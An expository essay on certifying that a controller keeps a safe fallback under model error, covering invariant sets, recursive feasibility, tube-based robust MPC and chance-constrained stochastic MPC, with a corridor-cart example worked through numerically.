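# Certifying that a fallback exists when the world model may be wrong

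## What is being certified when a plan is said to have a fallback?

A machine's plan might be the path of a warehouse cart or the sequence of valve settings in a chemical plant. One common reason for letting a machine carry out a plan is that it could abandon the plan at any point and reach a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can remain indefinitely without breaking a constraint. A fallback, which much of the literature calls a "backup", is the course of action that takes the machine to a safe state and keeps it there. A hovering drone is not in a safe state, because its battery will run out, but a drone standing on the ground may be.

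The claim that a fallback exists is a prediction, so it depends on a world model, a description used to predict the next state from the current state and an action. A certificate is a checkable argument that a fallback exists, together with the assumptions the argument needs, and it is simplest when the model is perfect. Control engineers have developed such certificates in detail, mostly within a method called model predictive control (MPC), and they state the assumptions clearly enough that one can ask what happens when an assumption fails. An approver, the person or body that reads a plan and decides whether a system may execute it, must ask the same question when an AI system produces a plan for a setting that nobody can model as well as a cart on a floor.

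### Existing, reachable, still reachable

"The plan has a fallback" can mean that a safe state exists, that the system can reach one from where it is now, or that it will still be able to reach one after the next step of the plan. An approver needs the third to be true at every step.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives a braking example in which safe states exist but the system cannot reach one. A cart rolls towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance, v²/(2a), is 0.25 m. If only 0.15 m remains before the required clearance from the wall begins, the cart cannot stop in time, even though it would be safe at rest anywhere short of that limit.

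If the same cart starts 0.30 m from the limit, it can stop with 5 cm to spare, so a fallback exists. But suppose the plan's first step is to coast for 0.1 seconds. The cart covers 0.10 m, which leaves 0.20 m, and it needs 0.25 m to stop. It no longer has a fallback, although it has broken no constraint and has moved exactly as the plan predicted. A state from which a fallback still works is called a recoverable state, and this cart left the recoverable states 0.05 seconds into the first step. An approver who checked only the starting position would have passed the plan.

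### Planning a few steps at a time

MPC means planning over a short horizon, executing the first step, and then planning again from the new state. In Lee's account, the controller starts each cycle by estimating the present state and updating its information about the surroundings. It then solves a planning problem over the next N steps and applies only the first input of the solution. The other N−1 inputs are predictions, and the controller can replace all of them at the next cycle, when the horizon moves forward by one step.

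The planning problem itself is a search for inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) that make some cost small, subject to conditions:

- the predicted path starts at the estimated present state, x(0);
- each further state follows from the model, x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i));
- every predicted state and every input respects its limits.

A plan is feasible if it meets all the conditions. Input limits describe what the actuators can do, and state limits describe where the system is allowed to be.

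Constant replanning does not protect the fallback by itself, as the braking cart shows. Suppose the cart starts 0.30 m from the limit and its controller looks two steps of 0.1 seconds ahead. Coasting for both steps would leave 0.10 m, which breaks no limit, so the controller may well choose to coast. One step later 0.20 m remains, and full braking still yields an acceptable two-step plan, because the cart would travel only 0.16 m within the horizon. At 0.2 seconds, after one step of braking, the cart has 0.11 m left and a speed of 0.8 metres per second, and no acceptable plan exists. The cart passed the point of no return long before the controller detected the problem. Lee gives the same warning about his own formulation of the braking problem, which places no condition on how the plan ends. He notes that feasibility over the horizon does not establish that a safe continuation exists afterwards.

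### Sets that a controller can hold

The remedy is to require every plan to end in a region where the system can stay. An invariant set is a set of states that some controller can keep the system inside forever. (Textbooks call this "control invariant" and use "positively invariant" for a set that the system stays inside under one particular control rule.) A set is invariant if, for every state x in it, there is an allowed input u such that f(x, u) is also in the set. Checking one step is enough because the system is then back in the set, where the same condition applies. For the braking cart, the standstill positions short of the limit form an invariant set, and the controller keeps the cart there by applying no acceleration.

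*Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, a page from a software toolbox for invariant sets, states that a controller can guarantee its constraints for all time if and only if the state lies inside a controlled invariant set. The "only if" half can be proved by considering the set of all states from which some controller could satisfy the constraints forever. When such a controller takes its first step from any state in this set, the new state is also in the set, because the same controller can continue to satisfy the constraints from there. The set is therefore controlled invariant. It follows that any fallback that lasts forever must start inside a controlled invariant set, even if its designer didn't think in those terms.

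MPC designers therefore pick an invariant set within the constraints, called the terminal safe set, and require every plan to end in it. The set comes with a terminal controller, a rule that picks an allowed input for each state in the set and keeps the system there. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, notes that requiring plans to end in the set constrains the planning problem, not the system. A cart may stay outside the terminal safe set for as long as it operates, provided each of its plans ends inside.

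Many designers leave out the terminal constraint, and in some problems a long enough horizon makes up for it. But Mayne cites an earlier result of his that when the limits on states are hard, meaning that no acceptable plan may break them, a controller needs a control invariant terminal constraint, explicit or implicit, to always find a next plan. The constraint counts as implicit in designs that start only from states where the best plan ends in a suitable set anyway. The process industries, the largest users of MPC, usually drop the terminal constraint, but their record is weak evidence against this result because, as Mayne explains, they avoid hard state constraints of every kind. With such constraints, something outside the model could leave the planner without any solution, and the plant would then need an extra mechanism for recovery.

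### The shift argument

Recursive feasibility is the property that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at the next step. With a perfect model and a terminal safe set, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the controller holds an acceptable plan with inputs

u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1)

and predicted states x(0), x(1), …, x(N), where x(N) lies in the terminal safe set. The controller executes u(0). Since the model is perfect, the system is now at exactly x(1). Drop the executed input from the front of the plan, and append at the back the input κ that the terminal controller picks at x(N):

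u(1), …, u(N−1), κ

The shifted sequence again has N inputs. It takes the system through x(1), …, x(N) to one new state, f(x(N), κ). The old plan met the limits at x(1), …, x(N−1), and x(N) meets them because it lies in the terminal safe set, which is within the constraints. The old inputs respected their limits, and κ does too because the terminal controller picks only allowed inputs. The new final state lies in the terminal safe set because that set is invariant. So the shifted sequence is an acceptable plan at the next step, and by induction an acceptable plan exists at every later step.

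This construction is standard. It appears in the tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), and *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) joins the tail of the previous solution to a terminal control law in the same way for quadrotor drones. The shifted plan also proves that the system settles at its target if, at each step in the terminal set, the cost assigned to the plan's end falls by at least that step's running cost. A fallback doesn't need this extra condition, only that the plan stays within the limits and the terminal set is invariant.

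The shifted plan is a ready fallback because it requires no new computation. It is the unexecuted remainder of a plan that has already passed every check, followed by the terminal controller. It may be a poor plan, and the controller will usually find a better one at the next cycle. The controller in *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (Asadi and Sharma, 2026) stores the unused inputs of each certified plan. If the optimiser later fails to return a plan that passes verification, the controller applies the stored inputs for up to N steps. By then the system has reached the terminal safe set, and the terminal controller takes over.

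In Asadi and Sharma's simulated test, the system has 160 state variables and counts as safe while its distance from the origin is at most 1. The terminal safe set is the ball of radius 0.4 around the origin. Inside it, the terminal controller reduces the distance to less than 0.908 times its previous value at each step and keeps the input below 0.83, within its limit of 1, so anyone can check by arithmetic that the system stays in the ball. Their analysis explicitly excludes outside disturbances and any mismatch between the model and the plant.

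### A cart in a corridor

A smaller example makes every later question easy to compute. A cart drives along a corridor, and x is its sideways offset from the middle in metres. At each step the controller applies a correction u, and the offset becomes

x⁺ = x + u + w

where x⁺ is the offset at the next step and w is an unmodelled push, such as a slope in the floor, a slipping wheel or a nudge from a passer-by. The offset must satisfy |x| ≤ 1, and the correction cannot exceed half a metre, |u| ≤ 0.5. The fallback is to return to the middle and hold there.

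We first take w = 0. From any allowed starting offset x, applying the correction u = −x/2 twice moves the cart from x to x/2 to 0. Both corrections are within the limit, because |x| ≤ 1 gives |x/2| ≤ 0.5, and the cart never moves further from the middle than where it started. Once the cart is at 0, u = 0 keeps it there. So the single point x = 0 is a terminal safe set, a horizon of two steps is long enough, and every allowed offset is recoverable.

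In a numerical example of the shift argument, a cart at 0.8 plans the corrections −0.4 and −0.4, with predicted offsets 0.8, 0.4 and 0. After the first correction, the cart is at 0.4 and the shifted plan is −0.4 followed by 0. If the controller's computer crashed then, a simple device storing those two numbers could return the cart to 0, provided that it kept the correction at 0 afterwards. A device that merely repeated the last command would take the cart to 0, −0.4, −0.8 and then −1.2, outside the corridor. Lee warns against treating a held command as a general fallback, and adds that even a controlled stop is not safe from every state.

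A smaller terminal safe set also shrinks the range of starting states from which a plan exists, which is the reason *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* gives for preferring large ones. With a horizon of one step and a terminal safe set containing only x = 0, only carts within 0.5 m of the middle have an acceptable plan. If the set is widened to |x| ≤ 0.5, one step is enough from anywhere in the corridor.

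When w = 0, the cart does not need to return to the middle. At an offset of 0.95, the correction u = 0 keeps it there forever, so this also meets the definition of a safe state, and the whole corridor is one invariant set. Most people would still prefer the cart to be in the middle, where it has a metre of room on either side. A certificate that assumes a perfect model gives no grounds for this preference, because under that assumption the extra room does not make the cart safer.

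### Where the model enters

The certificate relies on the world model in four places, and an error in any one of them can invalidate it even if the other three are correct.

Every plan starts from an estimate of the present state. Lee points out that an error in estimated speed can make a controller underestimate its stopping distance. If the braking cart's speed is estimated at 1.0 metre per second but is really 1.1, the controller predicts a stop in 0.25 m when the cart needs just over 0.30 m. Delay also causes errors, because the cart keeps moving while the computer works. At 1 metre per second, a calculation that takes 50 milliseconds produces a plan that starts 5 cm behind the cart's actual position.

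**The predicted path.** The shift argument assumes that the executed step takes the system exactly where the model predicted, which only a perfect model can justify. Mayne therefore grants recursive feasibility only "in the absence of unmodelled factors". If the corridor cart starts at 0.8 again and a push of 0.1 arrives during the first step, the cart lands at 0.5 instead of 0.4. The shifted plan, −0.4 and then 0, now ends at 0.1 rather than in the middle, so it is no longer acceptable. Another acceptable plan happens to exist from 0.5, but the proof did not provide it. Robust versions of MPC restore the proof by surrounding the planned path with a tube, a band that contains the real path for every error within a stated bound.

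Designers often introduce errors of this kind themselves by planning with a simplified model to save computing time. In simulations by Asadi and Sharma, a controller repeatedly crossed the safety boundary when it planned with a reduced model chosen only for performance and made no allowance for the reduction error. A controller that allowed for the error stayed inside the boundary. The conditions on the path also apply only at the sampling instants, and Lee notes that meeting them there does not guarantee safety in between.

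The predicted path covers N steps, but the invariance of the terminal safe set is a claim about all the steps that follow, so small errors matter more. A steady push of 1 cm per step has little effect on a two-step plan for the corridor cart. Yet if the fallback is to return to the middle and then fix the correction at zero, the same push carries the cart to the edge of the corridor in a hundred steps. Strictly, the single point x = 0 stops being invariant as soon as w can be nonzero, because no correction chosen in advance can cancel a push that the controller does not know. Robot designers often derive the terminal controller from a linear approximation, but Lee requires them to verify the set against the full nonlinear model. They typically compute the set once, before operation begins, so a mistake in it affects every plan the controller makes.

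A fallback is certified against a description of what counts as safe, and that description may be wrong. Someone chose the condition |x| ≤ 1, rather than deriving it from the equation of motion, because they believed that the corridor is wide enough, that nothing else is standing in it, and that a cart parked in the middle harms nobody. In the braking example, the limit moves with a forecast of where the wall will be, and Lee states that updating the forecast at each cycle does not guarantee that the cart can avoid a collision. Designers often make a limit soft, so that a plan may exceed it for a penalty, and the optimiser then reports success for a plan that includes a violation. This is reasonable for a limit on comfort, but if the limit on collisions is soft, an approver can't assume that a "feasible" plan satisfies it.

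Better prediction of x does not correct this last kind of error. If the middle of the corridor is in front of a fire exit, the cart can return there and hold its position exactly as predicted, and a monitor that compares predicted with measured offsets will detect no discrepancy.

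## How can a fallback be kept for every error within a stated bound?

Errors in predicting x are easier to handle than a wrong description of what is safe, provided that someone can state their maximum size, called the error bound. For the corridor cart, suppose that no unmodelled push moves it more than 10 cm in one step, so |w| ≤ 0.1. Robust MPC accepts a plan only if the system stays within its limits under every sequence of errors that the bound allows. It does not use probabilities, so ten pushes of 0.1 towards the same wall count as much as ten pushes that cancel out. Every guarantee below depends on the bound being correct.

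### Planning against the worst sequence of pushes

The most direct method uses a fixed list of inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) as the plan and checks it against every allowed sequence of errors. In one formulation that Mayne reviews, the planner picks the inputs that minimise the highest cost any such sequence could cause, hence the name min-max MPC. Designers can instead minimise the cost of the error-free path and apply the worst case only to the constraints. A fallback depends only on the constraints, so either objective works here.

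For the cart, the offset after i steps is

x(i) = x(0) + u(0) + … + u(i−1) + w(0) + … + w(i−1)

After i steps, the pushes add up to anything between −0.1i and 0.1i metres, and inputs chosen in advance cannot reduce that spread. After ten steps the spread is 1 metre to either side, and the corridor extends only 1 metre to either side of its middle. A ten-step plan must therefore aim exactly at the middle, and no eleven-step plan is acceptable from any starting offset.

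The cart is in no such danger, because a controller that measures the offset at each step and steers back can hold it within 0.1 m of the middle. The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that the controller will apply the whole list of inputs without measuring again, when in fact it will measure and replan after the first input. The effect is worse in unstable systems, where errors grow by themselves. If every offset doubled from one step to the next, the accumulated error could reach 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and then 1.5 m, taking the cart out of the corridor within four steps. Mayne warns that planning over fixed sequences can make the predicted spread so large that no plan is feasible. He adds that a longer horizon does not bring these predictions closer to what actually happens, although it does in ordinary MPC.

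The shift argument also fails, because the plan may now end in any of a range of states. The terminal controller picks a different input for each state, but a fixed list can hold only one input per step. For the cart, a suitable input exists at every step, but this is not guaranteed in general.

### Planning the responses too

Scokaert and Mayne proposed a remedy, feedback min-max MPC, in 1998. The planner chooses one input for the present step and, for each later step, a separate input for every history of errors that could have occurred by then. In a linear system with limits like the cart's, the planner only has to consider the extreme errors, here −0.1 and +0.1. The second step needs two inputs, one for each possible first push, and the third step needs four. Over ten steps the planner must choose 1,023 inputs instead of ten and check 1,024 sequences of pushes. If the error had two independent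 components, and so four extreme values, there would be more than a million sequences.

Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min max model predictive control*, consider constrained min-max problems generally too demanding to solve in practice. Mayne notes that for nonlinear systems the number of sequences to check can be infinite. He also finds the approach somewhat self-defeating, because engineers adopted MPC to avoid designing a single control law for the system in advance, and choosing a control law for each future step looks harder than that.

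Practical methods therefore restrict the responses to a simple form. The planner might choose only a number v for each step and apply u = v + Kx, where K is a gain the designer fixes beforehand. It might instead make each input depend on past errors, as in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025). Tube MPC keeps the planning problem smallest.

### A tube around the planned path

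Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, consider linear systems

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w

where w may take any value in a bounded set. The controller plans with an error-free copy of the system,

z⁺ = Az + Bv

where z is the nominal state, the position on the planned path, and v is the planned input. The real state differs from the nominal one by the error e = x − z. At each step the controller applies the planned input plus a correction that depends only on the error. With a linear correction, this is u = v + Ke. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

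e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w

Neither z nor v appears in this equation, so the error behaves the same way whatever path the controller follows. The designer can therefore find a robust invariant set for the error once, before operation begins. This is a set R such that if e is in R, the next error is also in R for every allowed w. If the error starts in R, it stays there, so the real state always lies in a copy of R placed around the nominal state. The tube is the band these copies form along the nominal path.

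For the cart, the correction −0.5e gives u = v − 0.5e, and the error then follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w. If |e| ≤ 0.2, then |e⁺| ≤ 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the errors between −0.2 and 0.2 form a robust invariant set. No smaller set works because repeated pushes of 0.1, starting from zero error, produce errors of 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching 0.2. With the correction, the spread that had reached 1 m after ten steps stays below 0.2 m at every step.

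The controller must leave room for the error by planning against stricter limits, which is called constraint tightening. The real offset may differ from the planned one by up to 0.2 m, so the plan must keep |z| ≤ 0.8. The correction may use up to 0.1 of steering, which leaves |v| ≤ 0.4 for the plan. The plan must also end in a terminal set that is invariant for the error-free copy under these stricter limits.

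| Ingredient | Condition | Value for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | depends only on the error e | −0.5e |
| Error set R | no allowed push takes the error out of it | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Limits on z | z + e is within the real limits for every e in R | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| Limits on v | v plus the correction is within the real limits for every e in R | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Terminal set for z | invariant without errors, inside the stricter limits | 0 |
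| Terminal safe set for x | the terminal set for z, widened by R | −0.2 to 0.2 |

In the last row, the certificate no longer guarantees that the cart stays exactly in the middle, because pushes of up to 0.1 can move it. The certified safe state is instead a band extending 0.2 m to either side of the middle, within which the cart may move indefinitely. Because of the bound, a parking position under this tube must also be at least 0.2 m from either wall, whereas the perfect model gave no reason to keep away from the walls.

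The tube's width depends on the correction the designer chooses. With a correction of −ke, for k between 0 and 1, the error set reaches 0.1/k to either side. At k = 0.1, the tube fills the whole corridor. At k = 1, it reaches only 0.1 m to either side, and the correction still needs only 0.1 of the steering. But if each correction arrived one step late, k = 1 would make the error oscillate without dying away, while k = 0.5 would still bring it down.

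Raković and Mayne choose the correction by minimising a weighted sum of the fractions of the state and input limits that the error takes up. In their example, a system with a position and a velocity, errors reach 0.5 in each coordinate. The upper limits on the two coordinates are 1.85 and 2, and the input limit is 2.4. Their reported feedback matrix implies that the tube takes up half of each coordinate's upper limit, leaving 0.925 and 1 for the plan. The correction uses up to 0.88 of the 2.4 allowed for the input.

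### Recursive feasibility under errors

The tube proof applies the shift argument to the nominal path, which no push can disturb because it exists only in the controller's memory.

Suppose the controller has an acceptable plan. The plan consists of nominal states z(0), …, z(N) and inputs v(0), …, v(N−1) that respect the stricter limits throughout, with z(N) in the terminal set and the present error x − z(0) in R. The controller applies v(0) plus the correction. The argument has three steps.

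1. The real state and the real input are within their limits now, because the stricter limits left room for every error in R.
2. The next real state differs from z(1) by an error that is again in R, whatever the push was, because R is robustly invariant.
3. At the next cycle the controller can start the nominal path at z(1), use v(1), …, v(N−1), and append the terminal controller's input at z(N). The error-free shift argument shows that this path respects the stricter limits and ends in the terminal set, and step 2 supplies the one remaining condition, that the real state is close enough to z(1).

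So an acceptable plan exists at the next cycle and, by induction, at every later one. Step 3 requires the nominal path to start at z(1) even though the cart is somewhere else. *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) therefore lets the planner choose the nominal starting state along with the inputs, provided the error is in R. With this freedom, the cart can recover from every offset in the corridor. A cart at x = 1 can start its nominal path at 0.8 and plan the inputs −0.4 and −0.4. The error is 0.2, so the first real correction is −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5, which is exactly the limit.

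*Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) follows the same three steps for a controller that acts on a continuous-time system. Its first step covers the whole interval between two decisions, so the theorem guarantees that the state stays within its limits between sampling instants too. The guarantee on the input is weaker, because the theorem only gives a formula for the largest input the controller could request. If this value exceeds what the actuators can deliver, the designer must check separately that they never saturate.

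We can test this on the push that invalidated the earlier proof, which left the cart at 0.5 instead of 0.4. The nominal path is still 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so the error is 0.1, and the next input is the planned −0.4 plus a correction of −0.05, or −0.45. If another push of 0.1 follows, the cart lands at 0.15 while the nominal path reaches 0. The plan is then to hold, so the next input is just the correction, −0.075. A third push of 0.1 takes the cart to 0.175, which is still inside the band, and no number of further pushes of that size can take it out.

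The fallback is now a rule for responding to measurements, so the simple device that stored two numbers would also need a working position sensor and the correction formula. If the sensor failed while the cart was at the edge of the band, uncorrected pushes could carry the cart to the wall in eight steps. An approver who accepts a tube certificate should therefore ask whether the fallback's sensors would still work after the failures that might trigger it.

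The cart can tolerate a bound of at most 0.5. If the pushes reach a size b, the error set under the correction −0.5e extends 2b to either side, and the correction uses b of the steering. At b = 0.5 this leaves nothing for the plan, so z and v must both stay at 0. No controller could handle a larger bound, because a steady push could then be stronger than the cart's maximum correction.

### Tightening that grows along the plan

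The nominal path can also start at the measured state if the tightening increases from step to step. The error is zero at the start of the plan, at most 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, so the planned offset must stay within limits of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825 in turn. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies this form of tightening to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, a small robot that falls over without constant correction. The assumed disturbance is an input error of up to 0.075 volts. Each step's allowance is 0.815 times the previous one plus the first step's allowance, so the allowance levels off at about 5.4 times its first value.

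Recursive feasibility then depends on whether the new tube fits inside the old one. Suppose again that a push takes the cart from 0.8 to 0.5 when the old path led to 0.4. The controller can apply the correction to the old path to get a new path of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.025. The new allowances are 0, 0.1 and 0.15, so the new ranges are exactly 0.5, −0.05 to 0.15, and −0.125 to 0.175. The old tube's ranges for the same moments were 0.3 to 0.5, −0.15 to 0.15, and −0.175 to 0.175. Each new range lies inside the corresponding old one, so if the old tube stayed within the limits, the new one does too. The designer must still choose a terminal set that absorbs the small shift at the end of the path.

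### Turning a wrong model into a bounded push

The proof uses only the size of w, so w can stand for any difference between what the model predicts and what happens. This includes errors in the model as well as the outside pushes considered so far.

A wrong parameter is the simplest case. Suppose the cart's wheels are worn, so that a correction u moves it by (1 + θ)u, where θ is unknown but at most 10 per cent in either direction. The prediction is then wrong by θu, which is at most 0.05 in size because |u| ≤ 0.5. If outside pushes add at most another 0.05, the total error is at most 0.1, and all the numbers above still apply.

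Now suppose that the wheels are sound but the floor slopes away from the middle and pushes the cart outwards by up to 5 per cent of its offset. Inside the corridor, where |x| ≤ 1, this push is again at most 0.05, and with outside pushes of 0.05 the total is again 0.1. Unlike the steering limit, which holds wherever the cart is, the limit on the slope's push holds only while |x| ≤ 1. The tube's proof uses this limit, so it relies on the same condition that the tube is supposed to guarantee.

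Induction keeps this argument from being circular. At the start, a measurement shows that the cart is inside the corridor with an error in R, so the bound holds for the first step. The next state is therefore inside the tube, and so inside the corridor, and the bound holds for the second step. At each step, the proof uses the bound only at a state already shown to be inside the region. The bound must be right everywhere in the region, because a single error above it could put the cart where the bound no longer applies, and then the proof covers none of the later steps.

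Whether a certificate exists also depends on the region the error bound covers. Suppose the slope's push could reach 40 per cent of the offset. Over the full corridor, the total error is then at most 0.45, the tube extends 0.9 m to either side, and the plan must stay within 0.1 m of the middle. At 60 per cent, the total error could reach 0.65 and the tube would need 1.3 m on either side, which is more than the corridor has. Confining the cart to a smaller region then helps. Within 0.5 m of the middle, the total error is at most 0.35, and the stronger correction −e produces a tube of 0.35 m, which fits inside the region and needs 0.35 of the steering. A certificate therefore exists for the inner half of the corridor under the stronger correction, although none exists for the whole corridor.

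Falugi and Mayne (2011), in *Tube-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems with unstructured uncertainty*, build this trade-off into a design method for unmodelled dynamics, which are parts of the system that the model leaves out and whose effects depend on past inputs. Liquid sloshing in a tank on the cart would be an example, since its push depends on how the cart has moved for some time. They assume that the omitted part's effect is bounded in terms of the signal that drives it. The designer picks a number c and constrains this signal so that the effect never exceeds c. The controller can then treat the omitted part as a disturbance of size at most c. A smaller c means a smaller disturbance but a stricter constraint on the signal. The signal must also have been small before the controller started, because otherwise the omitted part may still be reacting to old movements.

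Falugi and Mayne demonstrate this in a simulation of a 30-megawatt solar collector plant, where the controller sets the flow of a heated fluid. Their model leaves out the fast dynamics of the power plant that takes up the heat. These dynamics respond to the difference between the flow and its target of 5.53, and they assume the effect is at most 0.19 times that difference. With c = 0.48, the difference must stay within about 2.5, so the controller keeps the flow between 3 and 8, although the actuator allows 0.8 to 8. With half that c, the flow would have to stay between roughly 4.3 and 6.8.

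The tube can account for the real system's nonlinearity in the same way. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes the error with a linear equation and assumes a set that contains the difference between this equation and the true nonlinear one. The error set must then be large enough to cover both this difference and the outside disturbance. Here too each set depends on the other, because a larger error set includes states where the linear equation fits worse. The feasibility result assumes that a matching pair of sets exists, so the designer has to find one for the system. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* treats the terminal set similarly. Constants bound the model error inside the set, and the designer computes the set for a linear system with a disturbance of that size.

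### When the size of the error depends on where the system is

A constant bound has to cover the worst state in the region, which wastes room everywhere else. On the sloping floor the push is at most 0.05 + 0.05|x|, so it reaches 0.1 only at the walls. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, let the planner compute the size of the tube together with the path. The plan carries one extra number s, the tube's size, which follows

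s(k+1) = ρ s(k) + w̄(k), with s(0) = 0

where ρ < 1 is the fraction of an existing error that remains after one step of correction, and w̄(k) is the largest error possible anywhere in the tube at step k. For the cart ρ = 0.5. Along the path 0.8, 0.4, 0 the first allowance is 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.09. The second step starts from offsets of up to 0.49, which allows a new error of about 0.075 and gives a tube of 0.045 + 0.075 = 0.12. The constant bound gave 0.15 at the same point.

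Planning now favors paths through regions where the model is accurate, because a detour through a poorly known region enlarges the tube and leaves less room within the limits. A large error early in a long plan adds little to the tube at the end, because each later correction reduces it. A push of 0.4 in the first of six steps, perhaps from a wet patch of floor, adds only 0.0125 by the end, although the limits must still leave room for the full push when it happens.

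Köhler and colleagues prove recursive feasibility by the nesting argument, using induction over the steps of the plan to show that the new tube is never larger than the old one at the same moment. The proof also requires the error bound for a neighbourhood to be at least as large as the bound for any smaller neighbourhood inside it. They further assume that a feedback exists that draws neighbouring paths of the system together. The controller uses only a few numbers that describe how fast the paths converge, so nobody has to write the feedback down. Their framework does not cover unmodelled dynamics with memory, which they call an open problem.

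Uncertain parameters make the correction harder to design, because one feedback gain has to work for every parameter value the designer considers possible, and such a gain may not exist. For example, if a positive command could steer the cart either left or right, every gain would make the error grow in one of the two cases. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a common gain exists. Its controller builds the terminal set and terminal controller from the current parameter estimate, and it updates the tube and the tightened limits as the set of possible parameters shrinks. The paper proves that this scheme is recursively feasible.

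### Is it too complicated to use?

Mayne, who helped create this field, questioned its direction in 2015. His main concern was the process industries, where operators and engineers without special training in control must maintain many different controllers. A modest problem there has 150 state variables and 50 inputs, and even ordinary MPC must keep the horizon to ten steps or fewer to remain manageable. Robust planning adds many more constraints. Terminal sets with flat faces, which much of the literature uses, cannot be computed reliably for large problems. He also argued that operators need to see predicted paths they can trust, and that predictions from fixed input sequences are too inaccurate for this.

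Later work by Köhler and colleagues answers part of the objection, although they do not present it as a reply to Mayne. Their planning problem has one more state variable and one more input than ordinary MPC. A more precise method that they discuss adds one matrix for the tube's shape and another for the feedback, which together make 126 additional variables for a system with 12 states and 4 inputs. They acknowledge that their simpler tube is more conservative, so it will reject some plans that the more precise method would accept.

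Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2022), in *Scalable tube model predictive control of uncertain linear systems using ellipsoidal sets*, address how the planning problem grows with system size. They distinguish tubes that move a set of fixed size along the path, tubes that also rescale it, and tubes that move its faces separately. All three usually use sets with flat faces, whose descriptions can grow combinatorially with the number of state variables. A box has 4,096 corners in 12 dimensions and more than 10⁴⁵ in 150. Parsi and colleagues instead use ellipsoids, which need only one constraint each, and rescale them along the path. The size of their planning problem grows in proportion to the number of state variables. They tested the method in simulation on chains of masses and springs of increasing length and on a quadrotor drone with an uncertain mass in wind, both of which are quite different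 from a chemical plant.

The tube seems to me wrongly grouped with its predecessors in the complaint about operators. A planned path drawn with a band around it and the limits alongside is close to the display that Mayne recommends, and for the cart that drawing is accurate to within 0.2 m.

Mayne proposes keeping the tube without computing it exactly. A first controller plans a central path under limits much stricter than the real ones, perhaps half as wide. A second, ordinary MPC controller with no state constraints steers the real system back towards that path. An optimisation before operation begins determines how strict the limits need to be. For nonlinear systems, this optimisation has infinitely many constraints because it covers every starting state and every sequence of errors. Mayne suggests checking a sample if a stated probability of success is good enough.

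Falugi and Mayne had already designed the solar plant's controller in this way. They call computing the tubes explicitly "virtually impossible", so they try pairs of stricter limits in simulation, tightening them if some runs break a constraint and loosening them if all runs pass easily. They chose temperature limits of 295 and 615 kelvin, inside the real limits of 290 and 620, and they state that the procedure cannot ensure that the constraints are satisfied exactly. Their theorem covers every error within the bound if the stricter limits are strict enough, but they tested these limits only in a finite number of simulated runs.

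## What does a fallback guaranteed with 95 per cent probability promise?

A finite number of simulated runs can at best support a claim about probability, and many designers aim only for such a claim from the start. They describe the pushes by a probability distribution instead of an error bound and require each limit to hold with at least a stated probability. This requirement is called a chance constraint, and MPC that plans with chance constraints is called stochastic MPC. Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues (2015), in *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, suggest it for limits such as meeting the demand in a warehouse or keeping a reactor's temperature in range.

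Suppose the corridor cart's 1 m limit is a painted line with floor beyond it, so the cart can cross the line and come back. The pushes are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 m. About 4.6 per cent of them exceed 0.1 m in either direction, so the error bound used for the earlier tube would fail about once in 22 steps.

With the correction −0.5e, the error still follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w. Each step keeps a quarter of the error's variance and adds 0.05², so the variance settles at 0.05²/(1 − 0.25) and the standard deviation at 0.058. A normally distributed error exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5 per cent of the time. A plan that stays 1.645 × 0.058 = 0.095 m away from the line therefore meets a 95 per cent chance constraint, and the limit on the planned offset is 0.905 m instead of 0.8 m.

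The extra room depends on the assumed distribution being right. If the pushes really have a standard deviation of 0.075, the error's long-run standard deviation is 0.087, and a cart that holds at 0.905 is over the line in about 13.6 per cent of steps. A slope that adds a steady 2 cm per step would shift the average error by 4 cm and raise the rate from 5 to 17 per cent.

### Per step, per plan or on average

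The 5 per cent above applies to each step separately. If violations were independent, a cart with a 5 per cent chance of crossing at each step would cross at least once in 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The cart's violations tend to cluster because half of each error carries over to the next step, but the probability is still about 98 per cent.

These figures describe a cart that stays at its planning limit. A cart in the middle of the corridor is 17 standard deviations from either line and would practically never cross. But an optimiser will plan up to the limit whenever that improves its objective, so an approver should assume that the controller may use the whole allowance. Mayne describes an even weaker constraint in the literature, which applies only to the expected state. A cart under this constraint could aim at 1 m and be over the line half the time.

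A whole-plan constraint caps the probability that the system breaks any limit at any step. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) calls this a mission-wide constraint and notes that some authors use "joint chance constraint" for the whole mission and others for all the limits at a single step. An approver who reads "jointly safe with 95 per cent probability" has to find out which meaning the designer intended.

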